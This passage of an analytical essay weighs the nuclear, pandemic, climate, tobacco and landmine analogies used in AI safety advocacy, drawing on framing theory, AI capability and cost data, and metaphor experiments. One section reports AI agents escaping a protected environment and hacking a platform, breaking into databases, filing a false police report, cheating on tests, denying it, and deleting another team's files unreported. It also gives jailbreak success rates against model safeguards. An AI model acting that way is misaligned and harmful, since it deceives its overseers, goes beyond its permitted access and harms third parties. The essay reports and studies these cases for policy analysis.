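# Nuclear, pandemic, climate, tobacco and disarmament frames in AI safety advocacy: where they mislead and where they transfer

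## What does it mean to borrow a frame from an earlier campaign?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, from fraud to human extinction. Many people who work on it want governments to control the technology more strictly. Since a dangerous AI is hard to picture, they tend to explain it through older, familiar dangers such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, tobacco and landmines.

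The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

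Strictly, that sentence is only about priority. It contains no cause, no culprit and no remedy, and readers supply those from the comparison. Someone who thinks of nuclear war will think of rival governments, and of treaties between them. Someone who thinks of a pandemic will think of a thing that gets loose, with nobody in particular to blame, and of stockpiles and early warning. (Neither thought leads to a company as the guilty party, which may have made the sentence easier for chief executives to sign. It is hard to imagine the same names under "alongside cigarettes".)

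In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the time before the atomic bomb, drew from COVID-19 the lesson that institutions should be in place early, and asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. The headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) reported the same day that experts considered it "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics. Both turned a claim about how much attention the risk deserves into a claim about its size. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is "misleadingly simple" and risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The essay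 still uses a nuclear comparison, but prefers nuclear winter.

### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting a problem that identifies what is wrong, who is responsible and what people should do about it. An analogy is narrower and only points out ways in which two things are alike. "AI is like the bomb" is an analogy, and it becomes a frame once the listener concludes that the problem is an arms race between governments and the answer is arms control. A borrowed remedy is a policy, institution or tactic taken from the earlier campaign along with its frame, such as an inspection agency or a ban treaty.

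*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) gives the standard account of how movements use frames, which the two sociologists first set out in 1988. A movement has three jobs. Diagnosis identifies the problem and who is to blame for it. Prognosis, their word for the proposed solution, includes how to carry it out. Motivation gives people a reason to take part rather than merely agree.

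How a movement diagnoses a problem tends to limit which remedies it considers reasonable. In Benford's research on the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, everyone in the movement agreed on the danger but they fought bitterly over its cause. Some blamed the defence industry, others capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, the United States, the Soviet Union or both. Each answer supports a different campaign. Picketing a missile factory makes sense to someone who blames the defence industry, but not to someone who blames moral decline. Benford and Snow call this link between diagnosis and remedy a tendency that researchers still need to check. If it holds, it explains much of the force of a borrowed frame, because an advocate who adopts an earlier campaign's diagnosis also takes on most of the remedies that campaign considered reasonable.

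Benford also found that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it, and they made up for this by appealing to duty. This finding bears on talk of extinction. Citing a precedent is another way to help people feel able to act. "The world has cooperated over nuclear war" is partly a policy suggestion and partly an encouragement, and it can encourage people even if the policy suggestion is bad.

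Frames seem to affect whether movements win. Benford and Snow describe a study by Cress and Snow that compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to some kind of success. The most persistent condition was a robust diagnosis (an account of the problem) or prognosis (a proposed solution), and no other condition appeared in more than three of the six combinations. This is a single study of one kind of movement.

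The theory deliberately does not address whether a frame is correct, and a frame can convince everyone while proposing a remedy that does nothing. Benford and Snow ask why a frame convinces its audience, and part of their answer is who speaks for it. Peace groups put former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg on their platforms for much the same reason that the Center for AI Safety published its list of famous signatories.

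Campaigners can also attach a new issue to a norm that governments already accept. The political scientist Price (1998) calls this grafting in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a study of the campaign against landmines. Governments had long agreed that armies must not use weapons that cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, and the campaigners pointed out that a buried mine goes off under whoever steps on it. The existing rule therefore covered mines directly, without any analogy. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can try the same move. A suitable norm is harder to find for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who wants a prohibition, comes nearest by appealing to sovereignty, which an uncontrollable AI would take from every state at once.

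### When a likeness counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of an argument by analogy. An old case resembles a new case in some known respects and has a further feature, so the new case plausibly has that feature too. On the nuclear analogy, AI resembles the bomb in being dangerous and militarily useful, and inspection helped to contain the bomb, so inspection would help to contain AI.

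Bad arguments fit this form as well as good ones do. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed what the planets share with Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, some have moons) and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. In Peter Achinstein's example, "has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "has the same length as", so there is a formal analogy between swans and line segments. But the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so. Counting likenesses therefore doesn't show whether an analogy is sound, because most likenesses have nothing to do with the conclusion.

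In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to judge analogies. She put the old case in the left column of a table and the new case in the right, so that similarities run across the rows and causes run down the columns. She held that a feature of the old case can be carried over to the new one only if it is causally connected to features the two cases share, and only if the analogy does not fail at an essential point. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but on her view that analogy was no longer acceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change.

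The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy matches whole systems of relations rather than isolated features. This is a better test than counting similarities, but a close match can still mislead. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life may exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles Mars today more closely than it resembles the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but the analogy gives weaker support for life on Mars today because cold is bad for life.

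Paul Bartha's 2010 account sets two conditions for such an inference. In the old case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature one wants to infer. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

Someone who argues for a policy by analogy needs to know the causal link in advance, because nobody can test a treaty before adopting it. It is fair to object that people have reasoned well by analogy without knowing any causes. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and correctly guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. But Franklin went on to write "Let the experiment be made," and he could check his guess that way.

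### A test for borrowed remedies

Under Bartha's conditions, a borrowed remedy transfers to AI if AI has the feature of the old problem that made the remedy work. The remedy then works for the same reason it did before. If AI lacks that feature, the remedy might still do some good for another reason, but the precedent is no longer evidence for it.

Seat-belt laws are a neutral example. They have saved a great many lives in cars, but they would not protect cyclists, even though cars and bicycles both have wheels and a seat, use the same roads, and have riders who die in collisions. When a car crashes, it stops abruptly, and the people in it keep moving until they hit the windscreen or the steering wheel. A belt ties them to a heavy shell that crumples and slows them down with it. A bicycle has no such shell, so a belt would only fasten the rider to a few kilos of tubing.

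But a seat-belt law combines a device with a legal requirement. The requirement worked because belts were cheap, came with the car, and were visible to a police officer at the roadside. Bicycle helmets are also cheap and visible, but they don't come with the bicycle, and some people may give up cycling rather than carry one around, whereas few gave up driving over a belt. So the belt itself doesn't work on a bicycle, while the legal requirement carries over with a weakness that someone could measure. Many borrowed remedies also combine several parts, and it is worth testing each part separately.

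The same procedure shows that similar consequences prove little. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds the resemblance between AI and nuclear technology in their consequences, which are irreversible and possibly catastrophic, rather than in their physics. That resemblance is a reason for concern. But the paper also stresses that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights (the trained parameters that make a model work). If nuclear inspection worked because inspectors could track rare materials, the fact that AI could be as deadly will not help them track software.

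Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad, so each application of the test depends on facts about the particular case. Historians may disagree about why a remedy worked, or whether it did. An advocate and a critic will also start from different lists, because the advocate has an interest in playing up similarities and the critic in playing up differences.

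It is also too strict for some purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that people use the nuclear precedent for more than copying policies, for example to learn what will not work on AI, and that such uses need much less similarity. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer only to show that measures like the proposed ones "have been done before to some extent". A loose analogy can support that limited claim, and the speaker explicitly avoids claiming that such a treaty would be normal or certain to succeed.

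### Fifty-five ways of describing AI

The campaigners' comparisons are a small part of the stock. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five categories:

- essence, or what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien)
- operation, or how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids")
- relation, or how people stand towards it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
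- function, or what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser, the new electricity)
- impact, or its unintended effects (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk)

Maas argues that such comparisons affect policymaking at five stages. The first is engineering, where the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own. The second is research, where comparisons affect which scholars study a technology and with what tools. Third, they affect what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots". Fourth, they affect which policies officials consider. Someone who thinks of AI systems as products will turn to product-safety law and may miss risks that arise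 during development. The fifth stage is the courts. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have called the software a "collage tool", and others have answered that it is more like an art inspector taking measurements. These examples illustrate the influence of comparisons, but measuring it requires experiments on metaphor.

Maas also writes that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right about "AI is an alien", but it stops being right when somebody uses a metaphor to propose a remedy such as inspections, because whether inspectors can find what they are looking for does not depend on anyone's purposes.

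Maas's 55 analogies for AI include nuclear weapons and killer robots but not tobacco, pandemics or climate change, probably because Maas collected comparisons to AI itself. Critics who invoke tobacco compare AI companies to cigarette companies, rather than AI to cigarettes. Campaigners' frames compare whole episodes, each made up of a danger, the people behind it, and the way others brought it under control.

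### The five frames

Five such episodes recur in advocacy for stricter control of AI.

- In the nuclear frame, AI is a catastrophic technology that rival states race to build, so they need treaties and inspectors; the Center for AI Safety and Browne use it, and it is the dominant model in proposals about global catastrophic risk, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.
- In the pandemic frame, AI is a hazard that could escape its makers and spread faster than anyone can respond, so governments and laboratories should prepare early; the Center for AI Safety uses this one as well, and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biological laboratories.
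- In the climate frame, AI is a worldwide side-effect of profitable activity, so governments need a shared scientific assessment and then an agreement; its users are the people who want a counterpart for AI of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
- In the tobacco frame, companies sell a product that they know to be harmful and play down the evidence, so courts and regulators should force the facts out and make them pay; lawyers who sue AI companies use it, and so do campaigners for children's safety online.
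- In the disarmament frame, some kinds of AI are unacceptable whatever their benefits, so states should ban them as many of them banned landmines; campaigners against autonomous weapons use it, and those weapons are among the example prohibitions in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

Few advocates keep to one frame. Browne compares AI to nuclear weapons but proposes a prohibition, which is what the landmine campaigners sought; the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI mentions only "other technologies that threaten our civilization", which is too vague to suggest any remedy beyond coordination. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms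 Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports on a Rome declaration by laureates who want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, which is arms control for actual warheads rather than a comparison. The test should therefore start with the remedy an advocate proposes, whichever disaster they cite.

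## How does AI differ from bombs, viruses, carbon and cigarettes?

Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because only a few kinds of plant can enrich it. A court can change how a cigarette company behaves because the company depends on its customers for income. Remedies borrowed from such cases depend on facts such as who makes the dangerous thing, what else people can do with it, who earns money from it, and whom it has already hurt. AI is an awkward case on each of these points, and people who follow it closely disagree about the facts as well as the policy.

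### Leaders and followers

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, come from a handful of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor how customers use the models and cut them off. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them.

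How much the leading companies control therefore depends on how long open-weight developers take to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Older models had similar lags at release, 71 days for Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to follow the first atomic bomb, even with spies inside the American project, and eighty years later only nine states have nuclear weapons.

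The true gap may be longer than three months. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, eight of which use questions that the public cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, intentionally or not.

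The gap also varies with the skill. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had examined an earlier pair of models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, the better of the two matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one nearly seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

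It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap is narrowing. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a slight widening, from an average of three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The dispute hardly matters to anyone who wants a treaty, because governments usually need longer than ten months to negotiate one, but it matters a good deal to people who defend computer systems. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, and Anthropic has tried to use it that way. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer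 and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that an openly available model had strong abilities of the same kind. Uren (2026), writing on the security site Lawfare in June, thought the time to prepare had already run out, and read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

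Once an AI model has reached a given level of ability, the price of that ability also falls very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest at first, at 75-fold a year, and two years on it is still falling 4.7-fold a year. Readers fairly objected that part of the fall may be subsidy, since investors are covering AI companies' losses. They also pointed out that the price of a test answer leaves out the retries and human checking that real work needs, which probably get cheaper much more slowly.

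Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running the best available models is rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the falling cost of a fixed level of performance is a reason to worry less about open models, since the frontier companies' models are getting cheaper as well as better. That seems right about competition for customers but is much less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal who picks an open model probably does so to avoid being watched, and lower prices from Anthropic would not change that.

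Some proposals treat AI chips as a stand-in for uranium because making a new frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and very few companies supply them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's designs provide more than 66% of the AI computing power in use. The supply is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

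But chips can be smuggled across borders. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. China also has Huawei, which builds its own chips through a separate supply chain and made roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so China's share of the world's compute, about a tenth, seems to be enough to stay some three months behind the leaders.

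So a few companies control the newest AI, but not AI capabilities more than about a year old. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less before.

### No enrichment level

A technology is dual use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Uranium is the classic case, and its physical properties help inspectors distinguish civilian from military use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Inspectors can measure the proportion in a sample. The distinction is imperfect, because a plant that has reached 5% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%. Still, an ordinary power station has no use for weapons-grade uranium, so finding it there would be a warning sign.

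AI has no such measurement. A model is a large file of numbers, and training adjusts all of them together on text about all kinds of subjects, so knowledge of medicines and knowledge of poisons are not stored in separate parts of the file. A model that can reason about how a molecule binds to a protein can help design a drug, and it can apply the same reasoning to a toxin. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* pairs drug design with the making of new pathogens for this reason.

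Software shows most clearly that the same AI ability can serve both defence and attack. Someone fixing a security flaw and someone attacking it both have to find it and understand how it could be exploited, and their work differs only in the last step. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users, and work backwards from them to attacks that succeed with one click. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A published fix describes the flaw, and maintenance programmers want the same ability to read it.

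Because companies cannot separate the harmful abilities from the useful ones, they try to prevent misuse. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter conversations and ban people who keep asking. These safeguards do not remove the ability. In December 2026 the British institute, AISI, tested OpenAI's latest models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, in which the designers had left no deliberate way in. The models found a way in and solved it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests with the cyber safeguards switched off. The GPT-6.2 Astra that the public uses has the same ability, but safeguards restrict its use.

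The strength of the barrier depends on the company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security firm Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A determined person can try more than once, but the company may notice and close the account.

A developer can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model by closing their account. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but others found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*,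 GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with building cyberattacks, though it thought the model might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models. Even when an open model refuses, users may be able to get past the refusal. AISI's testers did this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused occasionally, by asking again.

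Some governments have tried to use training compute as a substitute for the enrichment level, imposing extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount. Compute has the great advantage that it can be counted, but it indicates only how capable a model is likely to be, whether a hospital or an attacker is using it. Measuring it is more like weighing uranium than testing how enriched it is. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they have the same problem, because a defender also wants a model that scores high at finding software flaws.

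A state that gives up landmines loses a weapon, but one that gave up every AI model able to find software flaws would also lose the best tool for fixing them.

### Who pays

The US Army ran the programme that built the first atomic bombs, at a cost of about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Private companies did much of the building. DuPont, which built the plutonium works, took a fee of one dollar beyond its costs. The government was the only customer, and nobody hoped to sell the product to the public. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese bombs were state projects too.

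Anthropic alone now spends more than that on compute in a year. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2023 it spent $433 million. Its compute spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. The money comes from customers and investors. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales extended over a full year, above $65 billion in August 2026. On 19 November the company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, the largest such sale on record, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

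These sums give many people a stake in continuing AI development. Closing the bomb programme in 1944 would not have bankrupted anyone's pension fund. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels or tobacco, where shareholders, employees and customers all lose something if the product goes away.

AI companies are under a pressure that cigarette companies never faced. A cigarette brand could sell much the same product for fifty years. An AI company that stood still would find free models as good as its own within months, and Epoch AI argues that this makes it hard for a company to keep a market advantage at any fixed level of ability. It has to build something better or compete on other services. SemiAnalysis reports that investors also fear cheap open models will reduce margins. Competitors that catch up quickly therefore push the leading companies to move faster, and a company that slowed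 down for safety would give up its main selling point, a model better than the free ones.

No government yet employs the people who build frontier models in the way the US Army employed the physicists who built the bomb, so a remedy that works by agreement between governments has to go through the companies first. This contrast can be overstated, because governments are deeply involved in AI and civilian nuclear power grew into a business. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, as states do with strategic goods, and it tightened and then partly loosened the rules in 2025.

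Outsiders can also influence AI companies through their need for profit, because companies with customers and shareholders worry about lawsuits, insurance and reputation, and a weapons laboratory mostly doesn't. But insurance disciplines a company by charging more for risky conduct, which is impossible when no insurer will take the risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a suit that campaign groups brought against the frontier developers in November 2026, cites Anthropic's statement to investors before its share sale that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover it.

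### What has gone wrong so far

As of late 2026, AI has caused some harm, and tests have turned up much more misconduct that hurt nobody. The catastrophes that campaigners mostly talk about remain forecasts. Critics of the nuclear and pandemic comparisons have often said that those dangers have killed people while the dangers of AI are imaginary, which is now only partly true.

The incidents that count as actual harm involve AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of just answering questions. According to the same complaint, hundreds of agents escaped from a protected environment inside OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. These are plaintiffs' allegations, but the core of the story has other support. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше,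 ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, identifies the platform as Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and reports that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and looking for the answers.

The plaintiffs list further cases, citing the New York Times, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters. OpenAI agents tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database without permission. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and one got around a paywall to reach vote counts from the state of Georgia. The plaintiffs also say that the companies are investigating thousands of "loss of control events". That number needs the most caution, because the term could cover anything from a break-in to an agent that ignored an instruction.

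Epoch AI, one of the victims, reported in November 2026 that AI agents had attempted exploits on its website in three events the month before and had impersonated its staff. The agents were part of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether AI behaves as its makers intend) involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs. They did not access any private data.

People have been careless with AI agents, and agents have broken into computer systems. The damage is slight compared with Hiroshima or lung cancer. (The harm to chatbot users, over which families are suing, is a separate and more serious matter.) The intrusions are interesting because no human attacker chose the targets. A landmine also goes off without anyone deciding whom to hurt, but unlike an agent, it stays where a soldier put it.

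Tests show how common this conduct is. In July the British institute gave hacking tasks to five frontier models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In December Gray Swan published a broader measure. It put agents through 25 scenarios in 11 settings, repeated each variant five times, and counted the runs in which the agent cheated to finish an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and did not report it.

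Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the results more believable. But the scenarios are designed to offer a way to cheat, and many real tasks don't, so 0.8% doesn't measure the rate in everyday use. Even a 0.8% rate would mean 8,000 cheating runs in every million.

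These results bear on the most important argument about AI's harms, which is whether the small ones are early signs of large ones. The plaintiffs think they are, and write that today's systems are the least capable there will ever be and already break the law without being told to. The July incident supports their view, because it began as cheating on a test and became a real break-in only because the enclosure didn't contain it.

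However, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the world's most capable models. Misconduct evidently does not rise in step with capability, and developers can reduce it by working on it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a very capable system that rarely cheats could do more damage than a less capable one that cheats constantly, and a more capable model might also be better at hiding its cheating.

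The complaint contains stark forecasts, many of them from AI developers. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, a phrase broad enough to include a large biological attack. A Google DeepMind paper raised the possibility of harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

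These figures are forecasts, not counts. An executive who calls his product a threat to humanity may be admitting a danger or advertising the product's power, and a company about to sell shares lists every risk its lawyers can identify. The forecasts could still be right, as physicists' forecasts of an atomic bomb were in 1940. But those physicists could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium, and no comparable calculation exists for superintelligence.

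Some older campaigns never had to argue from forecasts alone. Doctors counted cancers among smokers, and surgeons photographed children injured by mines. Climate scientists had forecasts and a temperature record that kept matching them. Advocates who warn about AI can point to break-ins, but they predict the end of the world. They connect the two with a theory about how AI behaves as it gets more capable.

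### Six dangers side by side

Which of these AI most resembles depends on the property being compared. Training a frontier model is like building a bomb in that it takes scarce equipment, but a finished model spreads more like a pathogen. AI also has a mixture of good and bad uses, as pathogen research does, and the money at stake resembles that in fossil fuels.

| | Who can make it | Other uses | Who profits | Harm by late 2026 |
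|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States with enriched uranium or plutonium; nine have them | Electricity, at a measurably lower enrichment | Government contractors | Two cities in 1945, and fallout from tests; nuclear war is a forecast |
| Pathogens | Nature, and skilled laboratories | Vaccines and basic research, often with the same organisms | Almost nobody, from an outbreak | Repeated pandemics; an engineered one is a forecast |
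| Greenhouse gases | Everyone who burns fuel or farms | None for most emissions, but the fuel powers the economy | Energy companies and their customers | Measurable warming, with worse to come |
| Cigarettes | A few large companies and many small ones | None | Tobacco companies, and treasuries through tax | Millions of deaths a year |
| Landmines | Many factories, and improvisers | None outside war | A few arms makers, modestly | Thousands of casualties a year, mostly civilians |
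| AI | A few companies at the frontier; anyone with a download some months later | Most of the economy, with no physical line between good and bad uses | Developers, chip makers and their investors | Intrusions by agents, and alleged harm to chatbot users; catastrophe is a forecast |

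## Do such comparisons change what people think or what governments do?

A misleading comparison between AI and uranium or cigarettes does little harm if voters ignore it and officials use it only to justify decisions they have already made. Writers on framing mostly assume that frames influence people. Experiments support this assumption, but the effects are much smaller than the famous experiments suggest.

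### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The best-known evidence comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students in California read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one with the same crime figures that described it as a virus infecting the city. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. Most of the others wanted to look for root causes or improve schools and the economy.

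These answers matched what people would do about a real beast or virus. In a preliminary survey, 28 people agreed that a city should hunt down a literal beast and cage or kill it, and should trace a literal virus and stop it spreading. The students borrowed these remedies for crime, although the report they read gave no information on whether crime in Addison had the feature that makes cages or vaccines work.

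The two psychologists ran four more experiments online. A single word produced a gap of 71% to 54%. But the metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence, which suggests that people use it to interpret whatever they read next. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as what swayed them, and most pointed to the statistics. The gap between the two metaphors was also larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

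That last finding made the work famous, but it has held up worst. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original study had no neutral version, so it couldn't show which metaphor was influencing people's views. They added one ("crime is a problem"), and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. Three experiments had about 250 participants each, and the fourth had 1,026 because the smaller ones could have missed a small effect.

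None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. On a scale from 0 (reform only) to 2 (enforcement only), the largest one found averages of 1.05 for people whose report called crime a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a plain "problem". Reading about crime did move people towards enforcement, whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch schemes. People rated these as leaning towards enforcement in 2011 but as closer to social reform by 2014. When the psychologists counted them as reform, a gap of about five points appeared in the largest Steen experiment and in a new one of their own.

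An effect that appears only after someone reclassifies the answers deserves caution, so the researchers ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between just two options, police patrols or better schools. In the beast group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Among Republicans 71% chose patrols, compared with 49% of Democrats, so the gap between parties was now almost three times the gap between metaphors.

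*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared a metaphorical message with a plain one. The 2011 crime study did not qualify because it lacked a plain version. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor will be closer to its message than a randomly chosen person who read the plain text about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if metaphor had no effect.

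The average combines two kinds of message with different effects. Messages that only used metaphorical words had an effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. Messages built on a metaphorical idea had an effect of 0.22. Election coverage that treats the vote as a contest and reports who is ahead is of this kind, even if it uses no vocabulary from sport. So are most of the frames borrowed from earlier campaigns. For example, "AI companies are the new tobacco companies" depends on a story about hidden evidence. But such messages also differ in content from the plain version, so part of the 0.22 may be ordinary persuasion.

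The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes such as policy preferences (0.10), and the pooled studies did not show a reliable effect on what people intended to do. Even these figures may be too high. Studies in journals found an effect of 0.13, while those in dissertations, conference papers and books found 0.05, as one would expect if journals prefer to publish striking results.

### Messages about AI

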